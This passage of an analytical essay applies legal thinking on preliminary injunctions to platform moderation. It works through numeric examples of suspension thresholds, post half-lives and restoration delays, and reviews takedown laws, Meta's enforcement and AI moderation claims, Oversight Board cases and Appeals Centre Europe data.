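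Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that the main purpose of these pretrial orders is to keep the court's options open. If a company is about to publish a rival's trade secret, an order not to publish it will be useless if the court waits until after the trial. Bray would have judges weigh the harm from acting, the harm from not acting and the prospect of learning more, counting only harm the court can't repair at the end. He also points out that a judge can limit an order to a day or a week and revisit it as evidence comes in.

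On a platform, too, only irreparable harm should count towards *H*. If the marketplace could recover most of the stolen money later, leaving a thief in the account for now might do 20 units of harm instead of 100. The marketplace would then need stronger evidence to act. Even with the best appeal process, the threshold would rise from 21% to 57%.

### Can anyone put numbers on these harms?

Swygert objected that the majority never assigned a value to any variable in its formula or explained how to measure one. Silberman likewise thought the formula gave a false impression of precision. Posner himself accepted that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and said the formula was meant to aid analysis rather than set a new legal standard.

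This criticism is weaker when applied to software. A judge can decide without stating a probability, but an automated system that acts on a score needs a cut-off. As Lena's case showed, any cut-off implies some ratio between the two harms, and leaving that ratio unstated doesn't make it more accurate.

The exact results are still unreliable, because nobody knows whether losing an account permanently is as bad as 250, 500 or 1,000 days of suspension. Across that range, the threshold runs from 13% to 34% with the best appeal process and from 61% to 84% with the worst. The example therefore supports demanding much stronger evidence when appeals are poor, but not setting the threshold at exactly 21% or 74%.

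Brooks (2023) makes the more basic complaint that the formula multiplies two incompatible ways of answering the same question. A court can decide who should get an order by asking who has the better legal case, or by asking which outcome would do less harm. Suppose two farmers claim the same land, and one is more attached to it. Property law gives her no extra claim for that. But if the court weighs harms while the case is pending, her attachment may win her the land for two years. Brooks thinks this lets judges replace the law with their own policy views until the trial is over.

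A marketplace could do something similar. A seller with a hundred times Lena's sales loses far more from each day of suspension, so her *W* and her threshold are higher. The marketplace would then leave the larger seller's account open on evidence that gets Lena suspended, though its fraud rules make no exception for large sellers. Brooks's argument rests on courts' duty to apply the law, which doesn't bind a company in the same way, but the unequal treatment is still hard to defend. Using one value of *W* for everyone would avoid this but ignore real differences in harm.

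Brooks would have courts consider how reversible each possible order is, alongside the strength of each side's case. He imagines a judge who would narrowly allow an execution today but sees a 40% chance that further evidence would lead her to find the death penalty unconstitutional. She should postpone the execution. If every available order is about equally reversible, he would have the court side with the party that has the better case. The expected-cost rule gives the same answer when the two harms are equal, because the threshold is then 50%.

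American courts don't all follow Posner's approach. Lynch writes in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a minority of federal appeals courts stopped letting great harm make up for a weaker case. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray criticizes a growing tendency to decide preliminary injunction requests on the strength of the case alone.

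### Objections to acting on expected cost

The calculation depends on *p*, and a classifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. A score is calibrated if, for example, 93% of the accounts that score 0.93 are hijacked. Suppose the true figure is 60%. With the worst appeal process in the table, the marketplace would suspend these accounts because 0.93 is above the 74% threshold. Each suspension would cost 0.4 × 280 = 112 on average, compared with 60 for leaving the account alone. With the best process, each suspension would cost only 10.8, so the inflated score would still lead to the right choice.

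A company can correct its scores by investigating a random sample of accounts at each score level and recording how many are hijacked. It can't rely on appeals, since the people who appeal aren't a random sample, and it has to repeat the exercise as thieves change their methods. It can also choose actions that depend less on an exact probability. Bray argues that errors in predicting who will win matter less when an order only preserves the court's options. Errors in estimating *p* also matter less for the two-day hold, which had a lower expected loss than either ignoring the flag or permanently banning the account for any *p* between about 7% and 99%.

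The rule adds up everybody's losses, so it already accounts for the objection that a small harm to each innocent person becomes a large one when software acts on thousands of them. Take the marketplace from the base-rate example, whose detector flagged 900 violators and 9,990 innocent users. If it held all these accounts for two days, the innocent users would lose 19,980 units and the marketplace would lose 54,450 on reviews, a total of 74,430. Ignoring the flags would lead to losses of 90,000, so the hold is better, but not by much. If an innocent user lost 2 units per day of suspension instead of 1, ignoring the flags would be better.

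Calculating each case separately can still give the wrong answer, because the cases compete for reviewers. If all 10,890 flags arrived together and the staff could review 1,000 a day, the average wait would be about five and a half days. The holds would then cost about 109,000, more than ignoring every flag. The marketplace should base its calculation on the wait that its own holds create, and stop adding holds when the queue gets too long. It should also count repeated holds on the same person, since a third one in a month may drive away customers who put up with the first.

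Even if the total is right, the people who bear the losses may not be the people who benefit. Lena didn't agree to lose six days of sales to protect other people's buyers, but those buyers didn't agree to be robbed either, so lack of consent doesn't by itself favour doing nothing. It does support paying Lena for her losses. Bray excludes the harm that an injunction bond would cover, because the defendant can recover that money if the order was wrong. A marketplace could similarly set money aside.

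Posner notes that the bond only caps what the manufacturer could recover, and that the manufacturer would still have to prove its losses. A willingness to pay also does not justify acting on every suspicion. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, opposed a proposal to grant an injunction to every plaintiff who had some claim and posted a bond for the defendant's damages. He wanted courts to keep considering the strength of the case and the irreparable injury to both sides.

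If a company thinks harm to innocent people should count for more, it can give that harm extra weight. Counting it three times would raise the threshold under the best appeal process from 21% to 45%. But this offers little protection when the feared harm is enormous. If *H* were 100,000 instead of 100, the unweighted threshold would be about one in 3,700, and almost any suspicion would justify a suspension. Silberman criticized Posner's formula for having no minimum probability of success. She notes that in a 1987 case, Posner wrote that a judge shouldn't grant an injunction to someone with only a very slight chance of winning, however strongly the balance of harms favours it. A platform can also set a minimum for *p*, but it has to justify that minimum on grounds of fairness, because comparing expected harms doesn't produce one.

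An easy undo may tempt a company to act carelessly, particularly if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a wrongful suspension does 27 units of harm in total, of which the marketplace bears only 3, in lost fees. If the marketplace refunds victims of theft, and so bears the full 100 units when it misses a thief, it saves money on average by suspending any account with more than a 3% chance of being used by a thief. When everyone's losses are counted, the threshold is 21%, so the marketplace saves money by suspending accounts between 3% and 21% that it should leave alone.

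Outsiders may also profit from wrongful suspensions. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that courts should count the undeserved gains from a mistaken injunction as well as the losses, partly because such gains encourage people to bring weak cases. If a rival falsely reports Lena and gains 20 units of her sales, adding that gain to *W* would raise the threshold from 21% to 32%. Lichtman would also add a thief's gains to *H*, which would lower the threshold again. The rival's gain gives him a reason to file more false reports, though some would object to counting it as a cost, since the sales are worth something to him.

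Making the marketplace pay the other 24 units whenever it suspends an innocent owner would correct its carelessness, because its threshold would then match the right one. But if it pays only when it admits a mistake, it has a reason to reject good appeals, which lowers *q* and makes each wrongful suspension more harmful. The payment therefore works best if someone independent of the marketplace decides the appeals.

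## Can a removed post be put back without loss?

People see most posts soon after they go up and rarely return for the ones they missed. A day of wrongful removal therefore does more harm when a post is new than when it is old, whereas in the marketplace example every day of a wrongful suspension was counted as equally harmful. Even if a platform restores a post's text, pictures and comments exactly, its author may regain very few of the readers lost while it was down.

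### From a warning label to deletion

Jonas, another invented user, runs a local news page. At noon he posts a video of a fight at a demonstration and asks witnesses to come to a meeting that evening. A classifier wrongly labels the post as celebrating violence, which the platform forbids. The platform can respond mildly or harshly, and its choice determines what a reversal can restore.

| Measure | What reversing it restores | What Jonas may still lose |
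|---|---|---|
| Warning label | The post without the label | Viewers who saw the label and scrolled past |
| Reduced distribution | The post's normal place in people's feeds | Many of the views it would have had in the meantime |
| Limits on sharing | The share button | Shares, and the views they would have led to |
| Temporary hiding | The post, with its comments and links | All the views it would have had in the meantime |
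| Removal with a copy kept | The post, and whatever else the platform saved | The same views, and perhaps comments and links |
| Permanent deletion | Nothing | The post itself, unless he has his own copy |

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that the effect of labels and obstacles to sharing depends on how users respond. A mistaken label therefore does Jonas little harm, but people who enjoy watching fights may ignore a correct one.

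Reduced distribution can harm the poster much more, and he may not notice it. The post looks normal on his own page, and he may blame the low numbers on a dull video.

If a platform keeps a copy of a post it removes, it can restore the post after a successful appeal or after discovering the mistake itself. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes the company doing both. Permanent deletion rules out both, because reviewers can no longer see the post to check the decision.

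### What a day offline costs

A post's half-life is the time it takes to reach half its total audience. Suppose Jonas's post has a half-life of six hours, and the number of new viewers per hour halves every six hours. The share of the audience still to come *t* hours after posting is then 2^(−*t*/6).

The platform removes the post after one hour, when 89% of its audience is still to come. It restores the post at hour 25, when less than 6% would have been left. The share lost is

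2^(−1/6) − 2^(−25/6) ≈ 0.891 − 0.056 = 0.835

A single day offline costs the post about 84% of its lifetime audience. Jonas also loses his witnesses, because the meeting is over.

This assumes that the restored post attracts viewers at the rate it would have reached by hour 25 if it had never been removed. The platform could instead show it in people's feeds as if it were new. That would compensate Jonas for the removal rather than undo it, and it would do more to raise his viewing figures than to help with his meeting.

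Half-lives vary a great deal. If the post had a half-life of 30 minutes, it would lose only 25% of its audience from the same day offline, because most people would have seen it before the removal. If it had a half-life of a week, as a bicycle repair tutorial might, it would lose about 9%.

Steady halving is also too simple for posts that spread by sharing. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) use a self-exciting process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely, as an earthquake can set off aftershocks. In an article for the London School of Economics, they define a post's half-life as the time it takes to generate half of its "offspring", the further posts it gives rise to.

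Suppose 100 people share Jonas's video, and each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average. The video will eventually get 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 shares in total. If the platform removes the video after the first 100, the removal prevents the other 400, and restoring the video a day later may not restart the sharing.

### Harmful posts spread early too

If the video did celebrate violence, preventing those 400 shares would be a success. Schneider and Rizoiu find that removal can substantially reduce the spread of the most harmful posts, even on platforms such as X, where posts have short half-lives. Faster removal always works better in their model, but removal after 24 hours still helps.

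Truong and colleagues simulated how delays in removing illegal posts affect their spread, using a network of about 10,000 accounts based on real Twitter data. When the average illegal post stayed up for less than nine hours, removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95–100%. With an average delay of a day, removal cut both the number of people who saw such content and the number of times they saw it by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal barely reduced the amount in circulation.

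Actual delays are much longer than a day. Truong and colleagues estimated them from about 500,000 records in the EU's transparency database, covering posts that five platforms removed as illegal in 2024.

| Platform | Estimated average time from posting to removal |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

These averages mix different kinds of content. Copyright cases made up about 90% of YouTube's records. On TikTok, the estimate was one day for content endangering children, six days for intimate images posted without consent, and 54 days for fraud. The records also cover only a small part of moderation, because platforms justify more than 99% of their decisions by their own rules rather than by law.

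Much of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the post. Platforms say they typically respond within 24 hours of a report, so a legal deadline that starts with the report can't do much to shorten the weeks before it. Automated detection can shorten them, which is a good reason to use it despite its mistakes.

The simulation leaves out part of the harm. It assumes that removal deletes a post from every feed, but people may already have saved it or sent it to friends. If a man posts an intimate picture of his former partner, the platform can remove the post within an hour but can't delete a copy saved on his colleague's phone.

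### How fast must restoration be?

Both mistakes do much of their damage early, so the speed of restoration has a large effect on the action threshold. Suppose that each view of a harmful post does as much harm as each lost view of a harmless one. The platform removes posts after an hour, and always restores the harmless ones. The rule *W* / (*W* + *H*) then gives these thresholds:

| Time until a harmless post returns | Audience lost (6-hour half-life) | Threshold | Audience lost (7-day half-life) | Threshold |
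|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 day | 84% | 48% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 89% | 50% | 75% | 43% |

If harmless posts were never restored, the threshold for removal would be 50%. For a post with a six-hour half-life, guaranteed restoration after a day lowers the threshold by only two points, so the platform needs almost as much evidence as it would for a permanent removal. In the marketplace, the success of appeals mattered more than their speed, but here even a perfect appeal process helps little if it takes a day.

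The 1% threshold leaves out the work of reviewing posts, and would flood any review team with harmless ones. All of the thresholds also depend on counting a view of an intimate image as no more harmful than a lost view of a harmless post. If it does twenty times as much harm, the 48% threshold falls to between 4% and 5%.

Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. For other cases, they suggest platforms could make a post less visible while assessing it. This is sensible, but a milder measure doesn't always need less evidence. If a platform halves everyone's chance of seeing a post instead of removing it, it halves both the harm it prevents and the harm it may do, so the evidence threshold stays the same.

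Choosing which views to cut helps more. The platform could stop recommending Jonas's video to strangers but keep showing it to his followers, who are more likely to have been at the demonstration. He would lose many views, but few of them would be from witnesses. If the video did celebrate violence, this would still keep it from much of its new audience. Viewers could also keep reporting the post or explaining in the comments what it shows, which would give the reviewer more evidence.

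### How laws provide for restoration

US copyright law has a formal procedure for putting posts back. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that hosts users' material does not have to pay damages for their copyright violations if, among other things, it promptly removes material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the site then tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake. The site must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner reports having filed a lawsuit.

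The wait gives the owner time to go to court. But ten business days is about two weeks, the bottom row of the table above. By the time a harmless video with a six-hour half-life is restored, it has lost practically all of the audience it would have had.

The sender of a takedown notice must swear that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. To have the post restored, the uploader must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Someone who posts anonymously about a powerful company may prefer to leave a false claim unchallenged rather than reveal their identity.

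The EU's procedure for terrorist content removes posts much faster. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), a national authority can order a platform to remove or block a post within one hour. The platform must keep the material for six months, or longer if legal proceedings are pending, so that it can be put back if the order turns out to be wrong. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*, users can challenge an order in court, or complain to the platform and ask for reinstatement.

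Keeping a copy for six months preserves the post and the evidence, but not the audience the post would have reached while it was down. If a platform deletes a journalist's report on an attack and a court restores it three months later, the report may be useful to historians but will no longer be news. Critics also fear that the one-hour limit will push platforms to automate removal, which would cause more mistakes.

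The Digital Services Act, which applies to illegal content in general, sets no fixed deadline for removal. Truong and colleagues note that it only requires platforms to act "expeditiously" and "in a timely manner", although Schneider and Rizoiu modelled a 24-hour limit. Germany had earlier required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar French law, partly because its deadline left no time to wait for a judge's ruling.

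The EU law's statement of reasons matters most when a platform reduces a post's distribution, because Jonas can't contest a limit he doesn't know about. The statement doesn't restore lost views, and even a reversal "without undue delay" may come too late for the post to reach most of its audience.

### Removal without a way back

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent after a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026), and the National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency immediately sent warning letters to several of them. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take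 down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit.

The Act's removal procedure has no counter-notice and no rule for putting an image back. The person requesting removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual, but doesn't have to do so under penalty of perjury. Critics warn that people could use the law to censor lawful posts.

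The law also gives platforms more reason to remove an image than to leave it up. A platform that fails to comply risks penalties, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from claims over the removal, provided the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. In its guidance, the FTC (2026) asks platforms to help people track their removal requests, for example by giving each request a number. The Act's removal procedure doesn't give the person who posted the image anything similar.

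Copying the copyright procedure would be a poor solution. If an abusive former partner sent a counter-notice, the victim would have to sue within about two weeks to keep the image offline. Each new view would also do harm that a second removal couldn't undo. A better safeguard would be to let the uploader object but keep the image offline until a person has reviewed it. A lawful post would still lose much of its audience, but that is easier to accept because wrongly putting an image back online would be much worse.

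### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025, Meta decided to accept more harmful posts in return for fewer wrongful removals. Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog, quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company's filters took down a lot of content they shouldn't have. Meta would now require "much higher confidence before taking down content". Zuckerberg acknowledged that, as a trade-off, Meta would catch less harmful content.

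Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the millions of items the company removed each day in December 2024 might have been removed by mistake, leaving aside large spam attacks. Meta raised thresholds, switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report posts.

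Raising a threshold spares only the posts the classifier was least sure about. Suppose 65% of the posts scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 break the rules. If a platform stops removing 100 of them, 35 harmless posts stay up, but so do 65 harmful ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is nearly twice as bad as leaving a harmful post up.

The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and hoped the lighter restrictions would extend beyond prominent US political topics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying.

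By Meta's own count, wrongful removals in the US halved between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the weekly reduction since the effort began at more than 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean Meta's judgement improved, because it also took action on less content in several policy areas, and a company that removes half as many posts at the same error rate makes half as many mistakes.

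Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better test of judgement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. These figures are higher than the 80–90% implied by the estimate for December 2024, but they still mean that about one removal in eleven or twelve is wrong. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Since users produced hundreds of billions of items, that could be tens of millions of mistakes in three months.

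The effect on harmful content is harder to judge. Meta estimates its prevalence, or how much of what people view breaks the rules. Prevalence changed little in most categories but rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The explanations below come from Meta's quarterly reports and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
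|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| End of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled, to about one view in 500, but people didn't necessarily see three times as much violence, because Meta changed how it labelled its samples in 2025. It then announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in later reports. Some of the increase was real and came from the new policy. Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, and then took steps to limit the rise.

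An average across all views can also hide serious harm to a small group. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report on abusive comments aimed at US politicians. Threats rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 afterwards, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The report attributes this to Meta cutting back its own searches for violations, but a before-and-after count can't separate that effect from changes in the political climate. On Facebook as a whole, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change, a much smaller proportional increase than in the abuse aimed at politicians.

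## Can a suspended account be fully restored?

Suspending an account takes down all its posts at once, and it can cut the owner off from private messages, stored photos, earnings and other websites. McConnell, a member of the independent Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that small business owners can lose their livelihood, and that other users can lose touch with friends and family and lose all their photos and past messages.

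Suppose the platform suspends Jonas's account for a month because of his video, then admits the suspension was a mistake. He also used the account to sign in to a website where he sells tickets to public meetings.

| What the suspension cuts off | What reinstatement brings back | What Jonas may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | The ability to post | A month of news he couldn't report there |
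| Messages | Old conversations, if the platform kept them | Sources who took his silence for a refusal |
| Stored files | Photos and videos, if the platform kept them | A story he needed them for |
| Income | Future earnings | A month's earnings, and advertisers who went elsewhere |
| Followers | The list of followers | The habit some of them had of reading him |
| Sign-in to other services | Access to those services | A month of ticket sales |

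The platform could pay Jonas for his lost earnings, but nobody knows what a source would have told him. Some of these losses are avoidable. The platform could tell people who write to him that he can't read their messages, so they can phone him instead. The ticket website could let him add an email address as a second way to sign in.

A ban can also extend to a company's other services. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes how the technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta had banned three times, lost access to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Many Europeans use WhatsApp for everything from work to childcare, so losing it can do more damage than losing a public profile.

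### From a feature limit to deletion

Companies use words such as "suspended", "disabled" and "banned" loosely, but the measures behind them differ in how far anyone can reverse them.

| Measure | What the owner can still do | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature limit | Everything except, say, broadcasting live | Switching the feature back on |
| Temporary suspension | Nothing, or only read, until a set date | Waiting, or ending it early |
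| Permanent disablement | Nothing | A decision by the company, which may refuse to consider one |
| Data deletion | Nothing | A surviving copy of the data |

A company can reverse even a "permanent" ban as long as a copy of the account's data exists. Once the last copy is gone, the account cannot be restored. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the ban is R3, because the owner needs somebody else to reverse it, and deleting the only copy of the data is R4.

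A company can therefore keep everything until the owner has run out of appeals, and for some months afterward in case new evidence turns up. It can also let the owner download any files that aren't illegal. With a copy of his files, Jonas could rebuild his page elsewhere, though he would have to find his followers again.

Meta's notices leave less room for correction. In March, Meta flagged the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband. According to The Next Web, Meta rejected her appeal a week later, told her all her information would be "permanently deleted", and said she couldn't request another review. If Meta deletes the data, it can't fully correct a mistake it discovers later.

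### Too little between a warning and a ban

The Oversight Board decided its first case about a whole account in June. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's decision to permanently disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, which the Board considered credible threats to shoot her.

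Meta hadn't acted on these threats when they appeared. The journalist knew people who worked at the company, and they had the account reviewed twice. Meta removed a post that insulted her after the first review, and found the threats only in the second. The Board criticized this delay and pointed out that a victim without such contacts would have had no way to get help.

It also thought the delay was unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had penalized him sooner. Meta normally punishes repeated violations through strikes, which are marks against an account that expire after a year. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and further strikes bring tougher penalties until Meta disables the account. Meta can skip these steps if a single violation is bad enough, as it did here, when the account was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it.

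Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the man from broadcasting live, not from posting. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do, so the penalty before a permanent ban has no effect on most people.

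The Board suggested putting an account in read-only mode for a set period. The owner could still see messages and photos but couldn't post, which is a more fitting penalty when the offence was a post. For severe violations with mitigating circumstances, the Board thought a long suspension with an end date might sometimes be enough. Like the hold in the marketplace example, these measures would give Meta better options than doing almost nothing or closing the account permanently.

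A warning is of little use if the user can't find out what will happen next. The Board found that, according to one of Meta's pages, a user is banned from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten. It also found no clear framework for deciding which violations are bad enough for an immediate ban.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for social media companies in general, including these:

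- Publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty.
- Tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played in the decision.
- Let users explain in writing why the decision was wrong.
- Keep the reasons and the appeal process available to people who have lost their accounts.

The Board also warned that an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. It wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a permanent ban.

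The case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some complained that Meta rejected their appeals within moments or that they couldn't download their content. A few had opened new accounts to get help, and Meta banned those too for evading the first ban. These complaints don't show how often bans are wrong, and the Board can't investigate them individually because it has no mandate to hear appeals from banned users. Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

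### Wrongful bans and Meta's claim about its AI

Hanson's case was one of several that the New York Times reported in July. According to Notebookcheck, Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception but never told her which post was the problem. Without knowing that, she could hardly explain why the accusation was wrong.

Meta suspended Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, sent Meta identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but The Next Web reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned him again within days over copyright, and then reinstated him again.

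Other journalists have had similar results. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that more than 500 people complained to the BBC last year about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* describes three banned users, at least two of whom had already had appeals rejected. Meta restored two of the users' accounts after the broadcaster asked about them, but stood by the third ban without explaining it.

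These hand-picked cases don't give an error rate, but they show that Meta could still restore accounts after telling their owners no, and the obstacle was getting someone to review them.

A Meta spokesman defended the company's newer AI tools, telling the Times that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new AI, but the appeals still failed.

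The evidence for the 13% figure is thin. The figure comes from tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no independent check and no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Meta's statement, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), gives the figure as an average for "enforcing against violating content", so it doesn't show how often the AI wrongly closes an account.

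Meta (2026) had earlier announced a more impressive result for one violation, adult sexual solicitation. In early tests, its AI caught twice as much of it as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said it would use such systems more widely once they consistently outperformed its current methods.

Some Meta employees think the company is moving too fast. In November, several told the Guardian anonymously that the AI often misunderstands context, particularly in languages other than English, and removes harmless posts. They said some moderation teams had shrunk by half, and that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake. Even if the AI makes fewer mistakes on average, as Meta claims, it could still make more in Polish or Swahili.

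Even if the 13% figure applied to account bans, the people whom Meta wrongly banned could be worse off. Suppose that out of every 1,000 innocent users, human reviewers wrongly ban 100 and the AI wrongly bans 87, and that all of them appeal. If a second person hears the appeals and independently gets one in ten wrong, 10 users stay banned. If the same AI hears the appeals with the same information, all 87 stay banned. The real gap would be smaller, because two people may well make the same mistake, but human review would still leave fewer users banned if appeals overturned more than 13 of the 100 wrongful bans.

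Meta says that people are still involved in appeals against disabled accounts, but some users who wrote to the Oversight Board believed that no person had been involved in theirs. Infobae also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which recorded 296 cases in the first half of 2026 in which the user had appealed. Only 98 of these had a documented reply, and it is unknown whether a person wrote any of the replies.

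Human reviewers' decisions on appeals also help improve the AI. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past appeal decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people decide fewer appeals, the company will have fewer corrections to learn from.

### What an independent appeal can establish

Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*. In 44% of the eligible disputes, someone wanted an account back.

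The Centre checks whether the platform followed its own rules. It reviewed the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| What the user disputed | Cases in which the Centre reviewed content | Share in which it disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| An account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

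The 59% comes mostly from disputes over harmful posts that platforms failed to remove, so it is little guide to wrongful bans. Like the success rate of appeals to the platforms themselves, it covers only disputed decisions, so it isn't an error rate for all decisions. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If 500 of the 10,000 people it wronged bring a dispute, along with 350 of the 990,000 it treated correctly, the platform will lose 500 of 850 cases, or 59%. The result would be about the same if it got 10% wrong but only one in 200 of the people it wronged brought a dispute.

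Campaign groups also affect the total. Three of them challenged hate speech that platforms had left up in more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and won 68%. They were looking for posts that broke the rules, so a high success rate is unsurprising.

The 35% figure for accounts may also be biased, because platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 3% of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. If platforms mainly send material when a ban is easy to defend, 35% is too low an estimate for the rest. If they have more trouble finding old posts, the bias could go either way.

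Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, said platforms often blame "operational limitations". But without the post that led to a ban, a platform can't properly check its own decision either.

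When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. A default decision shows that the platform failed to provide the evidence, but not that the ban was wrong, because the Centre hasn't reviewed the content. Counting defaults as errors would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%.

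A user who wins by default may still not get their account back, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding. Platforms must engage with the Centre in good faith, but it often doesn't learn whether they have complied. Its decisions also take 65 days on average, which is long enough to ruin a small business. As in the marketplace example, this delay means a platform should need stronger evidence before it suspends anyone.

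The process can work when the platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, and the user brought a dispute to the Centre in March 2025. In May, the Centre received the post and found that it didn't break the hate speech rule. It recommended restoring the post and removing the strike, and TikTok said it had done so. If the strike had stayed, the mistake would have counted towards a future ban.

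Some of the people with the most to lose can't use the Centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case would have been out of scope even if she had lived in the EU.

### An accusation can outlast the ban

Suppose a father photographs an infection on his young son's genitals at a doctor's request. His phone uploads the photo to his online storage, where a classifier flags it as child abuse. The company closes his account and reports him to the authorities. He loses access to his email, including the doctor's message that would explain the photo.

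If the company reinstates him two months later, he gets back his email and family photos. But he may have missed a job offer or a hospital appointment. The police have read the report and perhaps questioned his wife or searched his phone. If he told his employer why he couldn't answer emails, he can't take that back. Some people who complained to the BBC about their bans also feared that the police might become involved.

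Closing an account and reporting its owner are separate actions, and only the first can be reversed. Meta says it sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. If one in a thousand were wrong, there would be about 2,600 mistaken reports in three months.

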